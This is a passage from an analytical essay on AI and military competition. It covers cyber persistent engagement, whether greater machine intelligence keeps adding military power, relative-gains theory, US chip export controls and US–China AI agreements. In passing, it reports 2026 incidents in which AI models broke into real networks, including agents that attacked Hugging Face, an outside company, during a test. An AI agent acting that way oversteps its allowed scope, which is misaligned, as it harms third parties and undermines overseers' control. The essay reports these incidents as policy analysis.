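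Connected networks keep rivals in constant contact, so a state that waits lets its opponents choose what to attack and when. Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*, adds that many countries based their cyber strategies on a model of war and coercion that did not fit how states behave in cyberspace. On this theory, a country can never build enough and then stop, which is almost the opposite of Brodie's argument about the bomb.

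American forces have grown as if this were true. The Pentagon's central cyber force had 25 people in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018. Iran, China, Britain, France and others set up cyber commands too. But the American force started from almost nothing while the economy was moving online, so its early growth can't show that it will never level off.

### Why it has mostly stayed below war

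Continuous attacks seem to risk war. Chatham House quotes critics who called persistent engagement a "very high-risk approach", and reports that the head of French cyber defence worried about American operations on European networks. Healey and Caudill (2020) expected smaller gains than its supporters did, and a greater risk of encouraging attacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, had already objected that the debate over escalation focused too narrowly on attacks that might kill people or destroy things. They expected rivals to learn each other's limits through repeated contact and to compete within them.

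Robert Jervis, who had argued that nuclear superiority was pointless, and Jason Healey, who had helped to create the first American cyber command, reviewed the record of cyber conflict up to 2020. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) found that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with conventional force. States had sometimes even used cyber operations instead of force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed 150 people but let a cyber operation go ahead. Iran did not respond violently.

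American cyber operations against North Korea's missile tests fit the same pattern. They failed to stop the weapons programme but avoided escalation, according to the Cato Institute. A review of *Cyber Persistence Theory* in War on the Rocks judged that the war in Ukraine had not yet contradicted the book's prediction that cyber war proper would be rare.

Healey and Jervis thought this restraint would last only if the next few decades resembled the past few. In a severe crisis, expiry becomes dangerous. Suppose an attacker's access to a rival's air defences would normally last two years on average, giving it an 88 per cent chance of still working after three months. If the rival goes on alert and the average falls to one month, that chance drops to 5 per cent. An attacker that expects war then has a strong reason to strike at once. Vulnerable missiles create the same incentive, but governments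 can protect missiles by putting them in silos or submarines, an option they don't have with exploits.

It is less clear whether persistent engagement has made anyone safer. Lawfare credited the American operation to protect the 2018 elections with reducing the risk of Russian interference without apparent blowback. That is decent evidence that one operation worked, but Cyber Command had promised a broader result, a more stable cyberspace.

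In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) see no obvious fall in hostile activity after eight years of persistent engagement, and say that the consequences of attacks keep getting worse. They can't know how many attacks there would have been otherwise, and they acknowledge that some successes may be secret. Still, they point to a large fall that followed political pressure rather than cyber operations. China drastically reduced its theft of company secrets after the Obama administration made the theft a central issue between the two governments.

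Healey and Snyder also worry about what each side is trying to win. In what they call balanced competition, neither side wants or expects to dominate, and both limit themselves because escalation would be too damaging. If the rivals seek dominance, neither can easily accept losing, and each may take larger risks. They think American leaders are moving towards dominance, and quote a Pentagon official who said that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". So even if no level of capability is enough, the danger depends on how far ahead each side is trying to get.

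### AI on both sides

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 leave little doubt that AI can get into real networks. Healey and Snyder expect AI to increase vulnerabilities and improve attacks. They think it makes a cyber version of mutual assured destruction slightly more plausible, because cyberattacks have never been destructive enough for one and AI could change that. But even with more destructive attacks, a secure second strike would require the victim's access to the attacker's networks to survive, and the attacker could cut off much of that access by changing its systems before striking.

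The break-ins are much weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defence, because they don't show whether defenders with the same models would have found the holes earlier. In the stock example, suppose AI raises an agency's output from 12 exploits a year to 48. If exploits still last two years on average, the stock grows from 24 to 96. If defenders use AI to find and fix bugs faster, and the average life falls to six months, the stock stays at 24. If it falls to three months, the stock shrinks to 12.

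Ablon and Bogart suggest that attackers and defenders seldom found the same bugs partly because attackers often read code by hand, while many defenders relied on automatic testing. If both now use similar AI models, they will probably find more of the same bugs, and secret bugs will become public sooner.

How much fixing bugs helps depends on how many there are. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth as many after careful review. A carefully reviewed program of ten million lines might still have 300 to 20,000 bugs, though most would not be useful to an attacker. Fixing 200 bugs would make the program much safer if it had 300, but would hardly matter if it had 20,000.

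Defenders also have to install the patches. The Conficker worm still infected nearly a million machines six years after researchers discovered it and the vendor issued a patch. Factories and power plants often run old software because an update would interrupt their work. AI that writes a patch in an hour does little to protect a power plant that installs the patch two years later, and in the meantime the patch may show attackers where the bug is.

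### Models don't expire like exploits

A trained AI model lasts much longer than an exploit. A rival can't disable it by patching its own software, and a model that can plan a supply route today will be able to plan one in five years. Some military models are more fragile. For example, one that recognises tanks in photographs may fail when the enemy changes its camouflage. But the short lag of open models suggests that a country loses its advantage mostly because rivals catch up, not because its old models stop working.

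A model used for hacking is more like a workshop that makes exploits than a stockpile of them. Each exploit will eventually stop working, but the model can look for another. How many usable ones it finds still depends on the rival's AI. Suppose the leader's model can find 100 exploitable bugs in a rival's software. If the rival's own model finds 90 of them and the rival fixes those, the leader can use ten. If the rival then gets a model that finds 98, and fixes those too, the leader can use only two, even though its own model hasn't got worse.

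## Whether greater intelligence keeps adding military power

An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Dario Amodei gave this example in an October 2024 essay that also proposed that democracies seek military superiority through AI. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes the passage, in which he wanted people to talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much better a task goes when whoever does it is smarter. If those returns fell to zero in war, military AI would have its own point of sufficiency, at which a country could stop improving it without becoming less safe.

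Amodei thought that even very intelligent AI would have to wait for experiments, work without data that nobody had collected, and deal with systems too complex to predict. People and their laws would also slow it down, and physics would set absolute limits. Armed forces face similar obstacles. A model might design a better missile in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, obtain the explosives, build a production line and train the crews.

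### Diminishing returns without a stopping point

If military output is proportional to intelligence to the power 0.3, a country whose AI is ten times as intelligent as its rival's gets about twice the output, because $10^{0.3} \approx 2$. A hundredfold lead gives it about four times the output. Returns diminish steeply, but doubling the output can still settle a close contest. In the contest formula with $m = 2$, it raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent.

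Returns that shrink in this way never produce a sufficiency point. If output is $I^{0.3}$, writing the contest formula in terms of intelligence only changes $m$ to $0.3m$. A small lead in intelligence matters less, but a rival can still push the other side's chances towards zero by making its own AI smarter.

For a country to have enough, the results have to level off. A simple formula for planes and pilots does this:

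$$Y = \frac{IF}{I+F}.$$

Here $Y$ is military output, $I$ is intelligence and $F$ is everything else, such as factories, munitions and trained people. Output never exceeds $F$, however large $I$ gets. The table sets $F = 1$ for both countries and gives one country's chance of winning against a rival with unlimited intelligence.

| Country's intelligence | Output as a share of the maximum | Chance of winning, $m = 1$ | Chance of winning, $m = 10$ |
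|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 48% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.8% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 50% | 49.8% |

A country at 100 has nearly even odds whatever its rival builds, so it has roughly enough. A country at 10 has enough if $m = 1$ but clearly not if $m = 10$. So even when results have nearly levelled off, the remaining gap can matter if small advantages decide the contest.

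The table also assumes that both countries have the same industrial capacity. If the rival had twice as much of everything else, the country at 100 would win only a third of the time at $m = 1$ and almost never at $m = 10$. It would be short of weapons rather than intelligence, and the competition would shift to industry.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, has argued that intelligence has a limit of this kind. Noahpinion quotes him comparing improvements in intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which hardly shows once the ball is round enough. In computer chess, for example, the best programs now draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced ones. But chess has fixed rules and identical armies, and a program from the 1990s would still lose badly to a current one.

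### What no amount of computing can do

Some tasks have provable limits. In the RAND working paper *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Edward Geist and Alvin Moon proposed a way to identify them. Geist also doubted that AI would expose hidden nuclear forces. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, builds on earlier RAND work of this kind and points to limits in computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world.

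Complexity limits arise when the computation a problem requires grows faster than computers improve. Suppose a planner must decide whether to strike each of $n$ sites, and the choices affect one another so much that only checking every combination guarantees the best plan. There are $2^n$ combinations, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more sites in the same time. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) made a similar general argument against expecting too much of superintelligence, though it conceded that rules of thumb often solve problems that are intractable in the worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI can do, because the theory's results mainly concern fully general solutions.

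Chaos limits prediction because small errors in the initial measurement of a chaotic system, such as the weather, grow exponentially. If errors double every two days and a forecast is useless once they have grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Making the sensors a thousand times as accurate adds only another 20 days. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) treats this finite horizon as a basic constraint on AI, and *The Power of Intelligence* uses it to argue that even a superintelligence would be poor at some tasks.

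An army can often get around these limits. For example, it doesn't need to forecast the weather a month ahead if its drones can fly in any weather. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes a similar point about security, arguing that AI is unlikely to break mathematical limits and more likely to undermine the assumptions of the systems that rely on them. Without the key, no computer can read a message encrypted with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once, but an enemy can still bribe the clerk who keeps the key.

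### Unpredictable opponents

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time.

Suppose a convoy has to take one of two roads. An ambush on the narrow road would destroy all of it, and an ambush on the wide road would destroy half. Without any AI, the driver can roll a die and take the narrow road one time in three. The expected loss is then a third of the convoy wherever the enemy waits, so a brilliant enemy can't do better than a competent one unless it can find out how the die fell.

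Mehmet Ismail of King's College London proved a related result in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). No machine can outperform a human player in every possible game if that player is rational, is unpredictable and has access to the machine's strategy, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI*. But an enemy is unlikely to reveal its strategy, and a country can win a war without being better at every game.

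The die also stops protecting the convoy if the enemy's AI finds a way to watch both roads or builds enough drones to ambush both. Weisiger's argument is strongest against the idea that cleverness alone wins, and much weaker when an AI gives its owner new options like these.

He uses the German conquest of France in 1940 to show that even brilliant plans are gambles. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, but French and British generals might have understood the plan sooner and cut the attackers off. He writes that an AI could have found the best gamble but could not have made it safe. He also expects countries' existing precautions against human hackers to limit AI hackers, and says that AI would have no reliable way into systems that aren't connected to outside networks. Such access is still possible, since Stuxnet reached Iranian computers that were not connected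 to the internet.

### How armies use what they have

Weisiger's account of the battlefield resembles an older argument by Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argued that how an army uses its forces explains victory better than its numbers or technology. Since about 1918, modern firepower has killed troops who stay in the open. Armies survive by dispersing, using cover and moving in small groups while other units suppress the enemy with fire. Defenders also arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves, so an attacker who breaks through the first line meets another.

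In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British attacked German positions of this kind in Normandy with more than a thousand tanks and heavy air support. They gained several miles but lost hundreds of tanks and did not break through. In 1991 American forces destroyed a large Iraqi army in days. Biddle's explanation was that better weapons do far more damage to an army that makes mistakes, and that Iraqi troops had made many, including preparing their positions poorly.

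On this argument, better AI may help a great deal against a badly trained army but fairly little against a good one. Weisiger likewise expects the gap to widen between armies that have integrated AI and those that have not, but thinks an advanced military without AGI would fall behind by less than people expect. If so, a country with good troops and adequate AI could be reasonably safe.

The weak point in this reasoning is that AI may be able to supply the skill of using forces well. Training soldiers to disperse and still act together takes years. If software could coordinate thousands of drones in this way, a country with better AI could quickly have the army that Biddle describes without the training. However, new technology doesn't automatically bring the right organisation. CSET (2021) uses Germany's Blitzkrieg as an example of an army finding a new way to use motor vehicles and radios.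 Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also expects culture and doctrine to affect how far AI changes the military balance.

Winning battles may not be enough to achieve political goals. Weisiger notes that the United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He expects AI propaganda to have limited effect, since people who suspect a message is propaganda may become more hostile to the side that sent it.

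### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction fills in missing information, for example by estimating whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

Suppose a commander thinks that hitting a bus by mistake would be 20 times as bad as destroying a launcher would be good. The commander should fire only if the chance that the vehicle is a launcher exceeds 95 per cent. If the mistake would be only 5 times as bad, the threshold falls to 83 per cent. A better model gives a better estimate of the chance, but it doesn't determine the threshold.

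In the Brookings report *Artificial intelligence in war* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and there is plenty of relevant data. Military problems are usually more ambiguous, and reliable data are scarce, so they expect AI to increase the need for military personnel. Lindsay adds in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that commercial AI depends on supportive institutions that may be missing in war. An online shop can learn from millions of similar sales under stable rules, while an army may fight one large war in a generation against an enemy that changes its behaviour to spoil the data.

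The argument about data has held up better than the one about judgement. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) writes that judgement is as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age, and he puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had to choose many of their own steps in a long attack, which goes beyond estimating whether a truck is a launcher. The attack also supports part of Lindsay's case, because a commander would not want to leave the choice of targets to software that attacks an outside company during a test.

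Even if judgement stays with people, an army with better AI than its rival may still have an advantage. If two commanders had equally good judgement, the one with better predictions would win more often. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a reason to expect armies to keep their people, but it does not imply that better models will stop helping those people.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers some measurements, mostly for the narrow task of guiding drones to their targets. Scharre said in a September 2024 talk, *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that people remotely piloted most of the drones there, so the drones depended completely on their communications links. An enemy can make a drone miss by jamming its link. Software that recognises the target and steers the drone for the last part of the flight avoids this problem.

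Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are field estimates rather than results from a controlled trial, so pilots, targets and jamming may also have differed. If the estimates are roughly right, autonomous guidance cuts the average number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven (at 15 per cent) to between one and two (at 75 per cent).

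Returns from better guidance can also level off. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent gives five times as many hits from the same drones, but perfect guidance would add only another third. After that, a unit that wants more hits needs more drones. But if a new Russian decoy or jammer cuts the hit rate to 30 per cent, better software could again more than triple the number of hits. Weisiger expects this pattern to continue, since each successful weapon becomes an obvious target for countermeasures such as jammers or cheap netting.

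Large numbers of drones have not made breakthroughs easy in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of the damage to Russian equipment. Yet Russia captured less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2024. This fits Biddle's account, but it is weak evidence about what an AI lead could do, because both sides had similar drones and copied each other quickly.

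The demand for drones does suggest that numbers can matter more than quality. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examined how AI might change the balance between quantity and quality, among other military competitions. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* reports their finding that 950 cheaper drones would beat a smaller number of better ones. The best-known model of such fights, Lanchester's square law, makes a force's strength equal to the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units:

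$$S = qN^2.$$

Under Lanchester's square law, a side with half as many drones needs each one to be four times as good. If a tenfold lead in intelligence only doubles the quality of each drone, it makes up for at most a 41 per cent disadvantage against a rival's numbers, measured as the rival's excess over the side's own fleet. If the same lead doubled the number of drones instead, it would quadruple the side's strength. AI might therefore add more military power by increasing drone production than by improving each drone. The law assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone, which is seldom true over broken ground or under heavy jamming.

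### If AI builds the factories

Amodei thought the other inputs would be severe bottlenecks at first, but that intelligence would gradually overcome most of them, except physical laws. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. It lists assault rifles, jet aircraft, radar and the atomic bomb among the products of the last century. The methods Biddle describes would not have saved an army of 1920 from one with the weapons of 2020.

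This reply means that $F$ grows with $I$ in the formula for $Y$. Even if $F$ grows only as the square root of intelligence, the ceiling disappears and no amount of AI is enough. At high levels of intelligence, a tenfold lead then gives about three times the output.

Whether a short lead is useful would depend on how quickly production grows. Suppose two countries use AI to build drone factories of the same size, each producing 100,000 drones a month, and one country starts four months earlier. It stays 400,000 drones ahead, but that lead matters less as both stockpiles grow. If automated factories can build more factories, and production doubles every four months, the leader will always have twice as many drones, which makes it four times as strong by Lanchester's square law.

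So far AI has not removed the industrial bottleneck. American companies make many of the best models, but the Pentagon's plans for drone production are tiny compared with Ukraine's. Weisiger thinks an army with AGI would still be limited by how fast factories can replace destroyed equipment. He is probably right if the army's lead in AI lasts a few months. Over ten years, with AI designing the machine tools, the limit might be much higher.

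### How to recognise a plateau

The best test would be to repeat the same military exercise with successive generations of AI. Both sides would have the same drones, sensors and trained crews, but one would use the newest model and the other a two-year-old one. If the side with the older model kept winning about half its battles as both models improved, the returns to greater intelligence would have levelled off for that kind of battle. If it won fewer each year, greater intelligence would still be adding military power.

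To test whether greater intelligence stops adding military power, researchers would have to let both sides change their tactics between rounds of an exercise. A plateau in an exercise with fixed rules might vanish once the better model invented something the rules had not allowed. Researchers should also repeat the exercise with more weapons on each side. If better AI then made a difference again, that would show that a shortage of weapons had caused the plateau.

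Ukrainian units could use their strike records to compare the hit rates of old and new guidance software on similar drones, in the same week and on the same part of the front. If the new software's hit rate stayed only one or two percentage points higher, even after Russia changed its jamming, that would suggest the gains from better guidance had levelled off. It would be weak evidence about planning or weapons design.

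Military budgets might show a plateau earlier. If an army tested the latest models and still spent its next billion on explosives and batteries, it would presumably have found its AI good enough for the weapons it had. Its factories could then show whether the plateau was ending, because the army would soon want a better model again if AI cut the time to design and open a new munitions plant from three years to three months.

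## Whether concern for relative gains blocks cooperation on AI

As long as better AI keeps adding military power, a country may reject a deal that would improve its own AI because the deal would improve its rival's more. Suppose American and Chinese developers exchanged their methods for testing new models. Both countries would have safer AI, but if the Chinese developers had more to learn, China would also close part of its gap with the United States. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains, which are a state's gains from a deal compared with its partner's.

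### What a lopsided deal is worth

Joseph Grieco, a political scientist at Duke University, put the idea into a formula in 1988:

$$U = V - k(W - V).$$

$V$ is the state's own gain, $W$ is its partner's, and $k$ measures how much the state minds the gap between them. $U$ is what the deal is worth to the state after accounting for that gap. If the state gains 3 and its partner gains 5, $U$ is $3 - 2k$, so the state refuses once $k$ exceeds 1.5. If the partner gained only 3.5, the state would refuse once $k$ exceeded 6.

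The partner can sometimes save the deal by giving up part of its gain. If it pays the other state 1, both gain 4 and $k$ no longer matters. This is easy when the gains are in money, but a country may think no payment makes up for letting its rival catch up in AI.

A state that minds the gap will also accept a loss in order to impose a larger one. By Grieco's formula, giving up $c$ to cost the rival $x$ is worthwhile when

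$$x > \frac{1+k}{k}\,c.$$

A state with $k = 1$ would accept a loss only if its rival lost more than twice as much, and a state with $k = 0.25$ only if its rival lost more than five times as much. A state with $k = 0$ would never accept a loss to make its rival lose more.

Grieco also applied his argument to the prisoner's dilemma, according to CORDIS's *The absolute-relative-gains debate and the possibility of cooperation in varying situations*, a summary of a European research project. *Against racing to AGI* uses the same game to present the case for racing, which it then rejects. Each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter. In a single round, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

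If the game is repeated, each country can threaten to race permanently once the other has raced. With $k = 0$, that threat deters cheating as long as each country values the next round at least half as much as the current one. Under Grieco's formula, a cheater also gains from its lead, so the required weight becomes $(1+4k)/(2+4k)$, which is 83 per cent at $k = 1$ and 94 per cent at $k = 4$. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage makes cooperation harder because it raises $k$ and suggests that there may be no next round in which to punish a cheater.

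### When an advantage is useful in war

Robert Powell, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that $k$ needed explaining, and published a model in 1991 in which states care only about their own gains, but a state that gains more today may use its advantage in a war tomorrow. States in the model reject lopsided deals when the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make war tempting, but accept the same deals when those losses are too large, even though their goals are the same in both cases.

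The contest formula from earlier shows how this works. Suppose two countries each have an AI capability of 100, and a deal adds 3 to the first and 5 to the second. The exponent $m$ sets how much a small lead matters. The last two columns give the value of $k$ the first country should use, depending on how much it could lose if its rival won.

| $m$ | First country's chance of winning after the deal | $k$ if it could lose 100 | $k$ if it could lose only 10 |
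|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 45% | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 28% | 11 | 1.1 |

The country should refuse the deal only where $k$ is above 1.5, which happens when it could lose 100 and small leads matter a great deal. If Fearon is right that a secure nuclear force rules out conquest whatever the rival's AI can do, a country with such a force moves from the third column to the fourth, and the deal becomes acceptable in every row. Secure retaliation should therefore lower $k$, while the belief that a small AI lead decides everything, or could defeat the nuclear force itself, should raise it.

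Duncan Snidal, of the University of Chicago, argued that relative gains matter less when there are more states. Suppose a state gains 3 from a deal and compares this with the average gain of all other states. With only one other state, which gains 5, that average is 5. Adding a third state that stays out of the deal and gains nothing lowers the average to 2.5, so the first state comes out ahead and accepts at any $k$, however much it cares about relative gains. A state that refused deals would fall behind those that made them.

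Snidal's result is less reassuring for AI. President Trump said in November 2026 that China was second to the United States in AI and suggested that no other country was close. If Washington compares itself only with Beijing, the two-state case still applies. CORDIS also describes a challenge to Snidal's result when the gains are public goods, which benefit outsiders too. AI safety is partly a public good, because a country outside an agreement still gains if other countries' AI agents stop breaking into its networks. If the third state gained 4 this way, the average would be 4.5 and the first state would refuse once $k$ exceeded 2.

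Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model more constructive but thought it left out other reasons for caring about a gap in gains. That criticism is fair, since a government might fear economic pressure from a richer rival even if it ruled out war. But Powell's model is more useful for AI because it predicts when $k$ will be high.

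### Chips for China

American restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the clearest case of a relative-gains policy in AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The next month the government stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Officials cited Chinese weapons and surveillance as the reason, but the limits also covered sales to ordinary companies. The government tightened them in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the threshold.

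President Trump then loosened the export controls on chips. He let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in return for a share of the revenue. In a Fox News interview in November 2026, he suggested that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (reported in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). That is close to the policy Sullivan had abandoned, which lets American firms earn money from China while keeping China a few generations behind.

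The same month, the administration closed a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been renting them in foreign data centres. Miller writes in a newspaper column, *المعركة التالية هي حرب الرقائق*, that rented and smuggled chips may provide half or more of China's computing power. The Commerce Department's export control bureau said the new rule would stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments (BIS 2026).

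Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export.

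The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests videos or products. This exemption fits Powell's argument well, because a Chinese shopping site can make a lot of money with American chips, but the People's Liberation Army would find it hard to use better product recommendations against the United States.

American missile submarines are about as secure as any nuclear force, so in the table the United States belongs nearer the fourth column than the third. But it also cares about Taiwan and its other allies in Asia, so it might put its possible loss at 40. With $m = 10$, $k$ would then be about 1. Washington would accept the deal with gains of 3 and 5, but it would also impose controls if China lost more than about twice as much from them as America did. The controls therefore show that secure retaliation has not removed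 American fears, though it may have reduced them.

American officials' statements suggest a higher $k$. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Trump repeated in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). (The administration uses "SI", for super intelligence, to mean AI in general.) But a government that fully believed this would be unlikely to sell China H200 chips for a share of the revenue. Either the officials exaggerate or they disagree. Commerce issued the November rule, but the announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which WilmerHale sees as evidence of disagreement.

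China's behaviour is also mixed. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry. China may be turning down a good deal, but a country that depends on American chips has to worry that Washington will cut it off, as it has before. That worry is a likelier reason than the prospect of Nvidia gaining more from the deal. China also supports open-weight AI models, and Miller thinks it hopes to gain influence that way. A government that cared only about its position relative to its rival would be more reluctant to give that rival free software.

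### Talks about accidents

At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither side an edge, so under Grieco's formula concern for relative gains would not block it, however large $k$ is. As far as outsiders know, it also did not require either side to give anything up.

Trump and Xi reached the next agreement, which the White House announced on 25 September 2026. It provides for a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. China's State Council issued nearly the same text the next day, but with "AI" where the American version had "SI", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also left open which incidents would count and what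 each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to cover accidents that hurt both countries or could start a crisis. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a warning would likely be prompted by an AI agent breaking into networks in either country. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold.

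Even warnings can help one side more than the other. If developers in the United States have the most capable agents, more of the incidents will probably start with American agents, and the United States will send more warnings than it gets. A useful warning may also describe how the agent got in, which would help Chinese hackers until someone fixed the bug. Triolo said whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

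By November Bessent said he expected the two sides to go beyond a hotline and exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Cooperating on this would be harder, because a good test of whether a model can break into networks also helps its developers make it better at doing so.

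Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He denied that this had anything to do with competition, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. But no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, led by the officials who also run their trade talks.

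The record so far looks like this:

| Matter | Could China or the United States turn the gain against the other? | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| Newest AI chips | Yes | The United States refuses to sell them and now restricts renting |
| Older AI chips (H200) | Partly | The United States sells under licence; China buys few |
| Testing methods | Partly | Both expect to exchange some, by Bessent's account |
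| Warnings about AI accidents | A little | Agreed in principle, with no public threshold |
| Human control of nuclear use | Hardly | Agreed in 2024 |

Cooperation has gone furthest where each side would find it hardest to use its gains against the other, as one would expect from Powell's argument. Terrorism should belong near the bottom of the table too. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about AI helping individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Models that refuse such requests would protect both countries. The September announcement mentions only risks and incidents in general, but Melanie Sisson of Brookings includes deliberate attacks using AI among the incidents the channel might cover.

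This evidence is hard to interpret because the agreements that were easy to reach also required little of the governments that signed them. A government gives up little by promising to keep humans in charge if nobody checks whether it does. Even governments that didn't care about relative gains at all might sign agreements like these and avoid ones that required more.

The Cold War suggests that rivals can cooperate on more than preventing accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The following year they agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences, even though an uneven deal could have helped one side in a war. By then each could retaliate after any attack, which by Powell's argument should have made uneven deals less frightening. Chris McGuire, a former National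 Security Council official, doubts that the United States and China will soon reach similar agreements on AI. He thinks that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, and that the two countries may be able to achieve little more than the modest results of the September summit.

### What would count against the theory

Anyone can explain a refusal after the fact by saying that $k$ was high, or an agreement by saying that it was low. To test the theory, researchers would have to estimate $k$ beforehand, from how useful officials thought a particular advantage would be in war and how secure those officials thought their nuclear forces were.

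It would then count against the theory if the United States sold its newest chips to China while American leaders became more convinced that a small AI lead was decisive. It would also count against the theory if China agreed to a freeze that left the United States ahead while Chinese leaders doubted that their missiles would survive an American attack. If the United States refused Britain or Japan the same chips on the same terms, commercial rivalry would be a better explanation than fear of war, since neither ally is likely to fight the United States.

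Accidents offer a more immediate test. Suppose an AI agent from one country damages hospitals in the other, and nobody sends a warning even though both governments would clearly benefit from one. Concern for relative gains could not easily explain that. Secrecy or distrust would be more likely causes, and changing how the gains were divided would do little to help. If both governments instead required their companies to report incidents and shared the reports, they would have accepted a real burden to cooperate where neither gains much of an edge. That would be better evidence for Powell's argument than another promise to keep humans in control.

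## Whether limits can be set when no level is enough

A battleship was useful mainly if it could beat the enemy's battleships, so no number of them was sure to be enough if rivals could build more. Yet in February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their fleets by setting a ratio between them, and the three largest naval powers scrapped many of their ships.

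The contest formula shows why limits set as a ratio can work. With fleets of 500,000 and 300,000 tons and $m = 2$, the larger fleet wins 74 per cent of the time. If both navies halve their fleets, that chance stays the same and both countries save money. A country that has reached a sufficiency point can stop by itself, but countries competing for a relative advantage have to stop together, and each has to be able to see that the others have stopped.

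### Five, five and three

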